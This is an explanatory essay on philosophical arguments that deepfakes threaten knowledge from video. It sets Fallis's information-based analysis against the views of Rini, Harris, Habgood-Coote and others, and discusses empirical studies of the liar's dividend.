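# Don Fallis's argument that deepfakes threaten knowledge, and how it compares with Rini, Harris and Habgood-Coote

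## What is Fallis's argument that deepfakes threaten knowledge?

A deepfake is a realistic video, image or audio recording made or altered with machine learning, typically to show a person doing or saying something they never did or said. The word combines "deep learning", a technique that trains many-layered neural networks, with "fake". It came into use in 2017 on Reddit, where people were putting celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. Many deepfakes come from two programs trained against each other. As Matthews (2023) explains in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, one program generates footage from samples of the target person, and the other is trained to distinguish that footage from real recordings. Training continues until the generated footage is very hard to tell from real footage.

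Some deepfakes deceive no one, such as labelled satire and those that put historical figures into documentaries. Philosophers worry about how realistic fakes affect video as a source of knowledge, including genuine videos. Don Fallis, who teaches philosophy and computer science at Northeastern University, developed this worry in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020). He defines deepfakes a little more narrowly, as realistic videos only, and argues that they reduce how much information videos carry to viewers.

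### Why a video seems better than someone's word

People learn a great deal from testimony, or what others say, and this knowledge depends on the speaker's sincerity and competence. Perceptual knowledge comes from seeing or hearing, without relying on anyone's word. A photograph looks like a mixture of the two, because someone else took it but the viewer seems to see the scene. Philosophers have mostly grouped photographs with perception, because a camera records what is in front of it whatever the photographer believes. A painter who wrongly believes that there is a dog in the room may paint one, but a photograph of the same room won't show a dog.

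Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, trace several versions of this idea. Kendall Walton held that people see objects through photographs. Gregory Currie described photographs as traces of their subjects, and Dan Cavedon-Taylor argued that they are sources of perceptual knowledge. Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin made a more modest claim. Someone who looks at a cup on the table learns what it looks like and where it is. A photograph of Abraham Lincoln shows viewers what he looked like, but not where he is in relation to them. Cohen and Meskin therefore treat photographs as "spatially agnostic" sources of information. Their version is the closest to Fallis's approach, because a source can lose some of its information without losing all of it.

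Four papers make up most of the debate. Fallis's paper appeared online in August 2020. Regina Rini's *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) came out the same month, though her draft dates from June 2019. She argues that recordings help keep people's testimony honest. She is not a critic of Fallis, who cites her, with Deborah Johnson and Luciano Floridi, among the philosophers who had already warned about deepfakes. Keith Raymond Harris replied in 2021 that a video's force as evidence depends on its source and context, as he also argues in *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, an essay for Psyche. Joshua Habgood-Coote's *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023) criticized the more catastrophic predictions and stressed the social norms behind recordings.

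### False beliefs, unjustified beliefs and missing beliefs

Suppose a video shows a mayor taking a bribe. If it is a deepfake and viewers believe it, they acquire a false belief. News coverage usually focuses on this harm, but Fallis thinks there are two more.

One harm falls on viewers who watch a genuine video and come to believe, correctly, that the mayor took the money. A true belief counts as knowledge only if it also has a good enough basis, which philosophers call justification or warrant. Once fakes are common, a viewer who would have been just as convinced by a fake may lack that basis. The other harm falls on viewers who have heard about deepfakes and so do not trust the genuine video. They form no belief about whether the mayor took the money, and miss a truth they would once have learned. This can happen even if nobody is deceived and nobody has made a fake of this mayor.

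*Deepfakes and Political Misinformation in U.S. Elections* (Sorell 2022) reports an experiment by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick which suggests that the last kind of harm deserves attention. They showed 2,005 people one of three versions of a deepfake in which Barack Obama insults Donald Trump, then asked whether Obama had ever used the insult. Only 14.9% of those who saw a four-second clip said yes, as did 16.4% of those who saw a 26-second clip. More people were unsure than deceived, with over a third of each group answering that they did not know, compared with 27.5% of those who saw a full version that revealed the trick. Since every group saw some version of the clip, the figures cannot show how much of the uncertainty the deepfake caused. They also concern doubt about a fake, while Fallis's argument also requires doubt to spread to genuine videos.

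Fallis argues that when video fails, people often have no equally reliable source to fall back on. They need sources they can trust without much checking. Direct sight is one, but people can't go and look at events that are far away or already over. Fallis writes in *Seeing is not believing*, an essay for general readers, that videos are often the next best thing. An eyewitness report of the bribe would depend on the witness's memory and honesty, and a drawing would depend on the artist's.

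### Skyrms's measure of information

To say what videos lose, Fallis borrows an account of signals from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who published it in 2010. Skyrms developed it partly to describe communication among animals. A signal R carries the information that a state S obtains when the signal makes the state more probable, that is, when P(S given R) is greater than P(S). If a quarter of the snakes in a region are venomous, but four fifths of the brightly banded ones are, then the bands carry the information that a snake is venomous. One measure of the amount is

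log₂ [ P(S given R) / P(S) ].

Information is measured in bits, and each bit is one doubling of the probability. The snake's bands raise the probability that it is venomous from 0.25 to 0.8, which is about 1.7 bits of information.

For videos, let S be an event and R the appearance of a video that seems to show it. By Bayes' theorem, the fraction inside the logarithm equals P(R given S) / P(R). The denominator, P(R), is the overall chance that such a video appears. It averages the chance of the video if the event happened and the chance if it did not, weighted by how likely each case is. Deepfakes raise the chance of the video if the event did not happen, which is the chance of a false positive. This increases the denominator and shrinks the fraction, so the video carries less information. Fallis's critics can accept this step, since it is arithmetic.

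In this example, whose numbers are not Fallis's own, the prior probability that a politician said X is 0.1. If the politician did say X, the probability that a video of it appears is 0.5.

| Chance of such a video if the politician did not say X | Probability of X after the video appears | Information carried |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | about 0.92 | 3.2 bits |
| 0.1 | about 0.36 | 1.8 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | none |

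When fakes are rare, the video makes it nearly certain that the politician said X (certainty would be 3.3 bits). In the middle row, the video more than triples the probability that the politician said X, but the politician probably did not. In the last row, a video is as likely to appear whether or not the politician said X, so watching it should not change anyone's belief. Fallis described something close to this last case before his paper came out. He told Axios for its *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) that with cheap and easy deepfakes, videos and photographs would be "no more evidential, no more probative, than a drawing."

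The loss also affects people watching genuine videos. What they see looks the same as a good fake, so the evidence supports a probability of 0.36 in both cases. This is true whether or not viewers have noticed that fakes have become more common. Those who still trust videos as they did when fakes were rare will be far too confident, and even when they are right, their belief will rest on weak evidence. Those who have noticed will have doubts, sometimes about genuine videos.

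The words "to viewers" in Fallis's conclusion matter because how much information a signal carries depends on what the receiver can tell apart. If a forensic analyst can detect a trace left by the generating software, then footage with the trace and footage without it are two signals for the analyst, and the clean footage may still carry 3.2 bits. For a viewer who cannot see the trace, they are one signal. Even training may not help much. Matthews cites a study in which radiologists examined medical scans to which a deepfake program had added tumours. They missed the forgeries about 90% of the time, and still misdiagnosed 60% of the doctored scans after the researchers had warned them.

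Fallis ends the paper with the implications of his analysis for countering the threat, which on Skyrms's account can be done in two ways. The first is to make deceptive deepfakes harder to produce or riskier to publish, which lowers the chance that there will be a video of an event when the event did not happen. The second is to help viewers tell genuine videos from fake ones, through detection software or attention to where a video comes from. If a newsroom's checks reduce the chance of a false video on its broadcasts from 0.1 to 0.005, those broadcasts carry 3.2 bits of information again, even while the same footage from an unknown account carries 1.8. But this requires viewers to be able to tell the newsroom's videos from imitations.

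### Does less information mean a serious threat?

Fallis makes two further assumptions to get from less information to less knowledge. He assumes that the amount of information a video carries measures how reliable it is as evidence, and that deepfakes lower this reliability enough to matter. The formula doesn't determine how far reliability can fall before viewers stop gaining knowledge from what they see.

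Atencia-Linares and Artiga press on exactly this gap. They accept that deepfakes increase false positives and that videos carry less information as a result. They deny that the threat has to be serious, and they argue from the biology of animal signals. Harmless milk snakes copy the bright bands of venomous coral snakes, and each copy makes the bands a slightly worse sign of danger, yet predators go on heeding them. Biologists explain such stability by several mechanisms:

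- Sender and receiver may share an interest in accuracy, as a hungry nestling and its parent do.
- A signal may be physically hard to fake. Funnel-web spiders contest a web by vibrating it, and the vibration depends on the spider's weight.
- Faking may cost more than honesty. A sickly peacock cannot afford the tail of a healthy one.
- Other animals may punish cheats, as rhesus monkeys harass a monkey that finds food and fails to call.

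Atencia-Linares and Artiga find all of these in photography. People who sell a flat online or photograph their families mostly want accurate pictures, and so do the people who look at them. Cameras work automatically, which limits tampering. Faking a photograph takes more skill and time than taking one, and news organisations punish photographers who doctor their images.

Atencia-Linares and Artiga also consider how much harm false beliefs do. Suppose fakes come to outnumber honest videos, but most of the fakes show cats in funny situations. Believing something false about a cat does little harm, so viewers still do better by trusting videos than by ignoring them. In this broader sense, a signal is reliable if acting on it benefits people on average. Deepfakes also work only because people trust videos, so if fakes became common enough to destroy that trust, there would be no reason to make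 them. Atencia-Linares and Artiga expect honest and fake images to settle into a balance.

The argument from costs doesn't seem to answer Fallis, whose claim is about knowledge. In the middle row of the table, the video leaves a probability of 0.36 that the politician said X. Trusting it is still worthwhile if missing a truth is more than 1.8 times as bad as believing a falsehood. A viewer could therefore sensibly act on the video without knowing that the politician said X, because that is more likely false than true. The argument from balance has a similar limit. It makes a total collapse unlikely but leaves open where the balance lies, and a stable 1.8 bits would be a large loss for anyone used to 3.2.

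The mechanisms are the stronger part of the reply because they affect how many fakes there will be. Atencia-Linares and Artiga are right that Fallis needs to argue that false positives will become common enough to do serious damage. But their own case relies on the technology of 2022, when, they wrote, making a convincing deepfake took a graphics processor, editing skills and a lot of time. Image generators such as DALL-E and Midjourney have since let anyone who can type a description make lifelike pictures of people. Atencia-Linares and Artiga acknowledge that the signal could lose its force if faking became as easy as honest recording. They also grant that a single deepfake could do great harm in an election even if videos in general stayed reliable.

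### Which fakes count against which videos?

Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept that deepfakes lower the information in videos, but Sorell questions whether they must. Fallis writes as though all videos belonged to one group and every deepfake made the whole group less informative. Sorell imagines a popular documentary that puts a deepfaked Franklin Roosevelt into scenes from the Second World War. Roosevelt's small talk is invented, but the main events took place, and the film makes clear that it is a reconstruction. Copies of the film might become as numerous as the archive photographs of Roosevelt without harming anyone's knowledge of him.

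Other fakes never reach the viewer. Sorell gives the example of deepfakes on servers in Antarctica, which matter less to someone in London than fakes on sites they visit every day. Some fakes reach viewers but don't mislead them. A person who has never heard of a minor actor in a Moldovan television drama will form no beliefs from fakes of that actor, and a committed partisan may dismiss any video that discredits a favourite politician.

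Fallis can accommodate much of this, because his measure applies to one signal, one state and one kind of receiver at a time. A labelled reconstruction is a different signal from apparent archive footage, at least until someone cuts out a clip and posts it without the label. A fake that a viewer will never see adds almost nothing to that viewer's chance of seeing a false video. On both points, Sorell corrects the description of the videos viewers face but doesn't challenge Fallis's calculation. The partisan is a weaker example, because someone who dismisses every damaging video avoids being fooled by fakes but also rejects genuine videos, and so suffers the loss of true beliefs that Fallis describes.

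The damage deepfakes do depends on which people see which fakes and what those people already believe, so nobody can infer it from the number of deepfakes in the world. Sorell concludes that the power of deepfakes to do major harm is highly conditional. Fallis has given a way to state those conditions, but he has not shown that they hold for most videos.

### Unsafe belief instead of lost information

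Matthews agrees with Fallis that deepfakes threaten knowledge but explains the threat differently. He starts from a well-known puzzle in which Henry drives through countryside full of fake barns, façades that look real from the road. By chance, Henry looks at the only real barn and correctly thinks "there's a barn". Many philosophers deny that he knows this, because he could easily have been looking at a façade. They call his belief unsafe, meaning that in some very similar situation he forms the belief in the same way and is wrong.

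Matthews gives digital versions of such cases. In one, Derek, a radiologist, examines a genuine scan and correctly judges that it shows no tumour. Unknown to him, a hacker has put deepfaked tumours into every other scan in the batch. Derek's eyesight is good, but he could easily have opened another file and been wrong, so he does not know that the scan shows no tumour.

Fallis could explain the case up to this point in much the same way, using false positives. The two accounts diverge when Matthews reduces the number of fakes to one. A single forgery in a large batch barely changes the information that a scan carries. But whether a belief is safe depends on how similar the situation in which it would be false is to the actual one, not on how probable that situation is. Winning the lottery, for example, is very improbable, but a losing ticket would have won if a few balls had fallen differently.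 Matthews applies Duncan Pritchard's theory, on which knowledge requires a true belief that is due largely to the person's abilities and that could not easily have been false. Online environments do contain a few sophisticated deepfakes, so a world in which Derek meets one is close to ours, and on Pritchard's theory he lacks knowledge. The same reasoning applies to beliefs from online videos in general. If this is correct, one deepfake may be enough to prevent people from gaining knowledge from these videos, and showing that the loss of information is negligible, as Atencia-Linares and Artiga try to do, would not solve the problem.

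That is a lot to conclude from one fake, and Matthews treats it as a difficulty for Pritchard. He offers John Greco's alternative, on which a person can have an ability relative to an environment as long as beliefs formed there are almost always true. On Greco's view, Derek lacks knowledge when the batch is full of forgeries but has it when there is only one, so the frequency of fakes matters, as it does for Fallis.

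Fallis could also point out that people doctored footage and hired lookalikes long before deepfakes. If one nearby forgery were enough to destroy knowledge, it is hard to see how video ever supplied any. A measure with degrees better fits a source that was good but imperfect and is getting worse. Matthews can reply that such a measure still needs a threshold for knowledge, which Skyrms's formula does not supply. The intuition about barns is also less firm than philosophers once assumed, since Matthews notes several studies in which some people were inclined to say that Henry does know.

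### Fallis on the arms race

In a later interview, Northeastern Global News' *How one philosopher is thinking about the problem of deepfakes*, Fallis describes the makers of deepfakes and the makers of detection software as being in an "arms race". He expects tools for generating deepfakes to become easier to use and more widespread. Detection may also improve, but deepfake makers will train their systems to evade it. He does not expect ordinary viewers to become experts in detection. He suggests that social media platforms and other powerful companies should help, and that background software might warn people when a deepfake appears.

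Viewers can no longer treat videos and photographs as the gold standard, and should ask who the source of a video is and whether its content is plausible given what they already know. This advice fits Fallis's 2020 analysis, since viewers who consider the source can separate videos that carry a lot of information from videos that carry little. But they lose part of what made photographs special, which was being able to learn from them without taking anyone's word. Someone who has to ask who supplied a video relies on the supplier's honesty and care, much as a listener relies on a speaker's, although the video may still show far more than a speaker could describe.

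## Would distrust of recordings also weaken trust in what people say?

Rini argues that people's honesty depends partly on recordings. If she is right, distrust of recordings would also weaken trust in the people who supply them, which viewers need when they can't rely on the recording alone. The harm would also reach conversations and witness statements without video.

### How recordings keep speakers honest

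Rini first explains why it is reasonable to believe strangers. People who regularly pass on falsehoods become known as liars or fools, so even people of ill will have a reason to be truthful and careful. But a lie damages a reputation only if others find out about it, and recordings help them find out. This is why Rini calls recordings an "epistemic backstop" for testimony.

She calls it "acute correction" when a recording exposes a particular falsehood. In 1974, President Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, and his aides repeated his denials. He then had to hand over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. Supporters who had vouched for him felt betrayed, and he resigned within weeks. Recordings can correct honest witnesses too. After John F. Kennedy was assassinated, people in the crowd disagreed about where the shots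 had come from, and investigators used Abraham Zapruder's film to sort out their accounts.

"Passive regulation" can work even when there is no recording, because people know that someone may have filmed the event they are describing and so have a reason to get it right. After Donald Trump fired FBI director James Comey in 2017, he hinted on Twitter that he had tapes of their conversations, then admitted a month later that he had none. In Rini's view, the hint backfired because it reminded people that Comey, who surely knew about Nixon's tapes, had good reason to tell the truth.

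Rini thinks this constant background pressure matters more than the occasional dramatic correction. She gives examples of this pressure but no measurements of it. She only suspects that false testimony has declined significantly since recording became widespread, and much of her argument depends on that suspicion.

### From disputed tapes to careless speech

Rini worries less that people will believe deepfakes, which is the usual concern, than that they will stop believing genuine recordings. This would start with "backstop crises", in which a recording seems about to settle a dispute and someone plausibly dismisses it as a deepfake. She imagines a tape from late in the 2020 campaign on which Trump seems to collude with Russian intelligence. He says it is fabricated. Although she doesn't admire Trump, Rini writes that she would seriously doubt the tape, because many people would have a motive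 to fake it. Whether or not he was right, the public would learn that a reasonable person can reject even a "smoking gun" tape, and would start to wonder about the next one.

After several such crises, recordings would no longer count as perceptual evidence, only as testimony. Rini illustrates the difference with an 1857 painting of a temple at Agrigento in Sicily. She had visited the temple, and the painting looked wrong to her. A photograph showed that the painter had chosen an impossible viewing angle. She could rely on the photograph over the painting because it did not depend on anyone's word. A video that people believe only if they trust its maker is one more person's account, so they cannot use it to correct other accounts in this way. Speakers who know that they can dismiss any recording then have less reason to be truthful, and listeners have less reason to trust them.

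The paper warns that within a few years there may be little reason to trust what strangers say. Rini is more moderate in an interview with Zan Boag for *New Philosopher*. She expects ordinary people to exaggerate and shade the truth in their own favour more than they do now, but not to lie constantly. A politician could go further, stirring up racial hatred in front of a nationalist crowd and later telling everyone else that the footage was fake.

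### A loss of degree or a change of kind

Fallis describes a loss that affects a video's viewers and is a matter of degree. Rini describes a change in kind, which also affects people who never see the disputed videos. Habgood-Coote considers her account the clearest statement of the threat for this reason. He argues that a "merely quantitative" loss would not mean that people were losing touch with a common reality.

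Neither argument depends on the other. Fallis's applies even where nobody's testimony is at stake, as with footage of an unfamiliar animal. Rini's applies even if fakes are rare, since liars can claim a recording is fake as soon as people think that any recording might be. But Fallis's argument does support Rini's in one way, because if fakes are common, doubt about recordings is justified and better education would not remove it.

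It is less clear that Rini's argument requires videos to turn into testimony. Suppose a liar thinks there is a 20% chance that someone recorded the event and a 90% chance that people would believe the recording. The risk of exposure is 18%. If the chance that people would believe the recording is only 40%, the risk falls to 8%. If exposure would do the liar 100 units of harm, the lie is then worth telling for any gain above 8 units, rather than 18. More lies become worth telling, so partial distrust of recordings is enough to make people somewhat less honest, whether or not videos have turned into testimony. But many lies would still be too risky, so partial distrust would not destroy the norms of testimony. The collapse that Rini fears would require people to distrust recordings almost completely.

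### Why Photoshop did not have this effect

People have long been able to alter photographs, and the software Photoshop made it easy, yet they still rely on each other's word. Rini gives four reasons to expect worse from deepfakes:

- Recordings grip people more than still images do, perhaps because they unfold over time as experience does. Learning that they are unreliable may therefore be more of a shock.
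- Fakers can respond quickly to a challenge. In 2016, Trump's campaign denied that its manager, Corey Lewandowski, had grabbed a reporter, and said that no camera had captured it. Reporters then found two videos from different angles. These were convincing because nobody thought that anyone could fake such videos overnight.
- Fakers can mass-produce conflicting videos of the same event, until people give up trying to work out what happened.
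- Video has been the backstop for photographs. When a photograph from 2019 seemed to show Joe Biden nibbling his wife's finger on stage, a journalist looked for a video of the event to clear things up.

The points about speed and volume are stronger now than in 2020, when Rini was trying to look five or ten years ahead. The political scientists Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) note in *The Liar's Dividend* that people without special skills can increasingly make convincing fake video quickly and cheaply, and a typed description is now enough. The same is true of still images, as Rini thought it might be. Speed and volume therefore no longer distinguish video from photographs, but they do distinguish generated media from anything people edited by hand in Photoshop, and that difference is enough to answer the objection.

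The point about grip is weaker, since vivid footage may also be harder to disbelieve. Photoshop probably did so little harm mainly because video served as a backstop for photographs. Rini told Boag that when cheap photo editing arrived in the 1990s, videotape had already begun to take over from photographs as the backstop. Video has no such successor. But this can't be the whole explanation, because people were faking photographs long before there was video to check them against. Something else must have kept photographs useful then, and it might do the same for video.

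### Other checks on testimony

Sorell doubts that the possibility of being recorded influences most of what people say. He imagines Adam, who leaves a voicemail for a casual acquaintance claiming to be hard at work when he is in a bar. Adam knows he is being recorded but lies anyway, because the acquaintance won't hold it against him. Suppose a camera then films him walking drunkenly to his car, and the police stop him. He may now tell the truth, but probably because of the police's powers and the penalty for drunk driving rather than the camera. Sorell concludes that recordings help settle disputed testimony, as in criminal trials, but are not a check on testimony in general.

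Rini already accepts part of this, since she allows that the backstop may cover only testimony about public events, which is still a large and politically important category. The police case is harder for her because it suggests that recordings matter only when someone is ready to punish the lie. However, the threat of punishment is also weaker without good evidence of the offence, so Adam's honesty may depend on both the police and the camera.

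Sorell also denies that recordings were ever the last line of defence. People watched the attack on the US Capitol live on television on 6 January 2021, yet millions of Trump's supporters have denied it or explained it away. Sorell asks what more harm deepfakes could do to people who reject what they saw for themselves. He argues that Nixon's tape was so damaging because most Americans followed a few news sources that largely agreed on the facts. Today's divided audience might never pay enough attention to one recording for a backstop crisis to occur. But Sorell also mentions that recordings were used as corroboration in the criminal cases that followed the attack. Deepfakes could therefore still do damage in court, even though recordings failed to persuade many partisans.

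In a footnote, Habgood-Coote questions a more basic assumption of Rini's, that a check on testimony must not itself depend on testimony. He suggests that people may instead check testimonial sources against one another, in which case it "would not be such a disaster" if videos became testimony too. On this kind of view, which philosophers call coherentist, no source is the foundation for the rest, and each gains support by fitting with the others.

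Suppose that an event is as likely as not to have happened, and that two witnesses who have not conferred are each right 80% of the time. If both say that it happened, the probability rises to 94%, even without a recording. If losing the backstop of recordings made the witnesses less honest or careful, so that each was right only 65% of the time, their agreement would raise the probability to just 78%. Agreement would be even weaker evidence if both had repeated the same rumour or belonged to the same party. Mutual checking can therefore make up for some of the loss that Rini predicts, but it works least well in the partisan disputes that worry her most.

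### The cost of adjusting

Rini thinks it was reasonable to trust recordings, but she also argues that losing that trust because of deepfakes would be harmful even if it had always been excessive. People judged testimony without recordings until the nineteenth century, but nobody alive today learned to do so. People who suddenly had to might become too credulous or too suspicious. She also doubts that the old norms for judging testimony would work in a world of instant global communication.

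Distrust of recordings would hurt some people more than others. Smartphone videos of police brutality have helped Black Americans confront a disbelieving public. Rini told Boag that strong evidence in court will need a digital chain of custody, which documents how and when someone made a file and who has had access to it. She fears that ordinary people who film the police on their phones won't be able to provide one.

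These harms depend on how fast recordings lose their authority, and Rini is not consistent about this. She warns of a sudden collapse, but also describes a gradual loss over a series of crises. A gradual loss would give people time to learn. In *Deepest Fakes*, Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) expect courts to adapt even to fakes that nobody can detect, because courts have always had to deal with lying witnesses, and each side tests the other's evidence and brings in context. They also expect jurors to become better judges of video, and hope that the rest of society will too. But a trial has rules, plenty of time and two opposed parties, while someone scrolling through clips on a phone has none of these.

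### Do people disbelieve genuine recordings?

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a guilty person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. Schiff and colleagues tested whether politicians can gain this advantage in five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some participants then saw an invented statement in which the politician called the report false. In one version, the politician stressed that it is hard to know what is true nowadays, and in another, the politician blamed political opponents.

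Two of the experiments compared text with video. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each statement raised support for the politician relative to no response. Political psychologists regard 0.1 as a small effect and 0.2 as a medium one.

| Politician's statement | Scandal in text | Scandal on video |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to know what is true (2021) | 0.19 | no clear effect |
| Hard to know what is true (2022) | 0.24 | no clear effect |
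| Opponents are to blame (2021) | 0.15 | no clear effect |
| Opponents are to blame (2022) | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Lying about a written report therefore helped politicians, while lying about a video mostly did not. This supports Rini's premise that recordings hold people to account in a way that other people's reports do not, and suggests that the backstop was still working in 2022. The comparison isn't perfect, because politicians in the video condition claimed that the video was a deepfake, while those in the text condition only had to deny that the story was true. The deepfake claim may be harder to believe, since it implies that someone went to the trouble of making a fake.

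The one success against video came in the later experiment, where 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, compared with 22% in 2021. Growing awareness may explain the result, but Schiff and colleagues point out that the later experiment also drew on a different pool of participants and took place just after the 2022 elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger. All five experiments came before video generators were widely available, so the results may not hold today.

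The false claims did not reduce trust in the media. This is mild evidence against a general loss of trust, although only 23% to 33% of people who had seen no such claim said they trusted the media, so trust had little room to fall. Rini predicts a slow loss of trust after many public disputes, which a survey cannot reproduce with a single statement.

Tweets about the war in Ukraine show more signs of disbelief. In *Do Deepfake Videos Undermine our Epistemic Trust?*, Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023) analysed 1,231 tweets in English, German and French from the first months of the 2022 invasion. Users called real media fake in 60 cases, correctly identified deepfakes in only 11, and pointed to signs that a video was not a deepfake in 25. In another 85, they expressed fears about deepfakes undermining trust in footage of the war. Many of the false accusations concerned a video in which a flaw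 in the footage made Vladimir Putin's hand seem to pass through a microphone. Some users also began to doubt Ukraine's genuine evidence after its government released an openly labelled deepfake and other computer-generated video.

These numbers cannot show how common such distrust was, because Twomey and colleagues collected only tweets that contained the word "deepfake". They also cannot show that deepfakes caused it, since some of the users may already have been inclined to conspiracy theories. Twomey and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that is better evidence of cause. In it, teaching people about deepfakes made them better at spotting fakes but reduced their ability to recognise real media by 9%.

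### Has there been a backstop crisis?

A false claim that a recording is a deepfake can cause a backstop crisis only if the recording would normally settle the matter and enough people find the denial plausible to keep the dispute open. In 2018, the Japanese finance official Junichi Fukuda denied harassing a reporter who had recorded him. He said he could not tell whether the voice was his, because he only ever heard it through his own body. Rini reports that the public did not believe him and he soon resigned, so the recording still settled the matter.

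Diamantis and colleagues mention Trump's false claim in 2024 that photographs of the huge crowds at Kamala Harris's rallies were fake. He tried to use doubt about AI to discredit genuine images, but this falls short of a backstop crisis. Many people saw the crowds in person, so the photographs were never the only evidence. They were also still images, which Rini thinks may already have lost the authority that video has.

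An earlier case in Gabon comes much closer. President Ali Bongo had not been seen in public for months after a stroke when he appeared in a video in late 2018. Some opponents believed that he was dead and that the military had faked the video to stay in power. According to Rini, the accusation contributed to a failed coup. Bongo later reappeared, and she now thinks it unlikely that the video was a deepfake. The video should have settled whether he was alive, but the question stayed open until people saw him, after soldiers had already tried to seize power. The coup attempt alone does not show that people in Gabon trusted recordings and each other less afterwards, which Rini's larger prediction would also require.

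## Can trusted sources protect knowledge from video, and what harm remains?

The people in power in Gabon stood to gain if viewers believed the video of Bongo, so anyone who distrusted them had reason to doubt it, however lifelike it looked. Harris (2021), in *Video on demand*, argues that a video's strength as evidence depends on its source as well as its content. An audience may reject realistic footage from a dubious source and accept poor footage from a source it trusts. Harris doesn't expect deepfakes to change this, so he thinks fears of a general collapse of knowledge are overblown. People who trust the right sources can avoid much of the damage.

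### How one channel can keep its value

Harris notes that Fallis's measure can describe the loss of evidence from deepfakes. The measure can also express Harris's own argument. In the earlier example, the prior probability that a politician said X is 0.1. Deepfakes have become common, but a broadcaster still checks its footage, while an anonymous account does not.

| Source of the video | Chance of such a video if the politician did not say X | Probability of X after the video appears |
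|---|---|---|
| Broadcaster | 0.005 | 0.92 |
| Anonymous account | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| Either, equally likely, and the viewer does not know which | 0.0525 | 0.51 |

The average video is now much weaker evidence, but the evidence from the broadcaster's videos is as strong as before. Viewers can benefit from this without being able to spot a deepfake, as long as they know which source they are watching and which sources are careful.

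However, the broadcaster's figure must stay low. If hijackings and mistakes raised it from 0.005 to just 0.03, the broadcaster's video would leave the probability of X at 0.65. In July 2020, hackers took over the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and more than 100 other prominent people to promote a bitcoin scam, and they could have posted deepfakes instead. Harris accepts that perhaps no security measure can rule this out. But getting a video onto a trusted channel is much harder than making one, and better security can make it harder still, so he sees protecting channels as an important part of the defence.

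In *Real Fakes*, Harris (2022) compares relying on trusted channels to trick-or-treating only at familiar houses, which would be safe even if the stories about sabotaged sweets were true. He adds that people who use only a few channels will miss some truths.

### How likely is a fake to turn up?

In *Real Fakes*, Harris discusses Fallis's account as one explanation of how fakes can deprive a true belief of the warrant it needs to be knowledge. He extends it to fake news, fraudulent science and doctored photographs, all of which make their genuine counterparts less informative. He finds a second explanation in Fallis, that forming beliefs from videos may no longer be reliable enough to produce knowledge. Harris asks what has to be true of the fakes for the damage to occur, without choosing between these explanations and several rival theories.

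Fallis, like Atencia-Linares and Artiga, compares fakes to harmless snakes that mimic venomous ones, which suggests that what matters is how many fakes exist. Harris disagrees, imagining a genuine video of a politician using a slur, released just before an election. No similar deepfake exists, but only because the politician's opponents cancelled their plan to make one when the real video appeared. Viewers could very easily have been fooled, even though no such fake existed.

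Harris thinks the threat to knowledge depends on the "propensity" of convincing and relevant fakes to turn up in a particular environment, which depends on who is able and motivated to put them there or remove them. On his view, people's ability to make fakes is not enough to threaten knowledge, because people are always able to lie and yet we learn from what they say. If it were enough, a video of a politician uttering a platitude would be as doubtful as one of a politician using a slur.

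Fallis can easily accept this, since his formula uses the chance of a false video, not the number of fakes. Harris's account explains why that chance varies. The chance of a false video from a broadcaster can stay at 0.005 while fakes multiply elsewhere, because the broadcaster's staff have the means and a reason to keep fakes out.

### Does reliance on sources concede Rini's point?

In a footnote, Habgood-Coote points out a difficulty for this defence. He writes that, from Rini's point of view, anyone who answers deepfakes by ranking sources is "effectively conceding" that deepfakes have changed the status of video. For her, a video that viewers believe because they trust the broadcaster is only the broadcaster's testimony.

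Harris partly conceded this in a note in *Video on demand* (2021). He wrote that as deepfakes spread, video will arguably become less able to provide perceptual knowledge, although some videos may still provide testimonial knowledge or another kind that depends on trust. He is firmer in his October 2024 essay for Psyche, where he calls it an oversimplification to say that watching a video used to be like witnessing an event and is now like being told about it. People could always make "cheap fakes", a term coined by Britt Paris and Joan Donovan for videos made misleading by simple means such as changed speed, a lookalike or a false caption. Viewers therefore always had to consider where a video came from.

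This reply creates a dilemma for Rini. If any reliance on the source turns video into testimony, then video was already testimony when it served as a backstop, so becoming testimony can't be what destroys the backstop. If only heavy reliance turns video into testimony, then deepfakes have merely increased a reliance that was always there.

But Harris does not show that the increase is small. Slowing down a clip or changing its caption could not produce several minutes of a famous politician, in close-up, saying whatever the faker wanted. The content of such a video used to rule out most easy ways of faking it, so viewers had to trust the source only to rule out the remaining ways, but now they have to trust it to rule out nearly all of them.

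Trusted sources can still do part of what Rini says recordings do, which is to check what people say and keep them honest. A broadcaster's video can check a politician's denial because it can be independent of the politician, even if viewers rely on the broadcaster's word that the video is real. This works best for public figures, whom broadcasters follow. It does much less to keep ordinary people honest, because the only recording of a quarrel between neighbours may be on one neighbour's phone.

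### Strangers' footage and partisan trust

Videos from unknown bystanders are the hardest case for Harris. In the example above, one anonymous clip leaves the probability at 0.36. A second clip, filmed independently from another angle, would raise it to 0.74. But Harris warns in Psyche that generative AI could mass-produce videos that agree with one another, and the second clip adds almost nothing if one person made both. A newsroom could find the person who filmed the event, check the location and publish the footage under its own name. But it can't do this for every clip, and bystanders would then depend on an institution to vouch for them.

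On the propensity view, the problem is smaller for some footage. Few people have a reason to fake a video of a flooded street, so such a video is probably still good evidence even if it is anonymous. But many people have a reason to fake a video of police violence, or to call a real one fake, so the loss is greatest for the footage that matters most politically.

Another problem is that partisan distrust can lead viewers to disregard good evidence from a careful broadcaster. Suppose one viewer trusts the broadcaster, while another thinks it would show a fake as readily as an anonymous account would. After watching the same video, the first puts the probability of X at 0.92 and the second at 0.36.

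Harris admits that people can withhold trust when they should give it, or trust the wrong sources, and that others can exploit their trust. Widely trusted broadcasters showed the Moon landing live, yet some viewers decided that it was staged. People who trust the wrong source may miss even obvious signs of manipulation, especially if they want to believe what they see.

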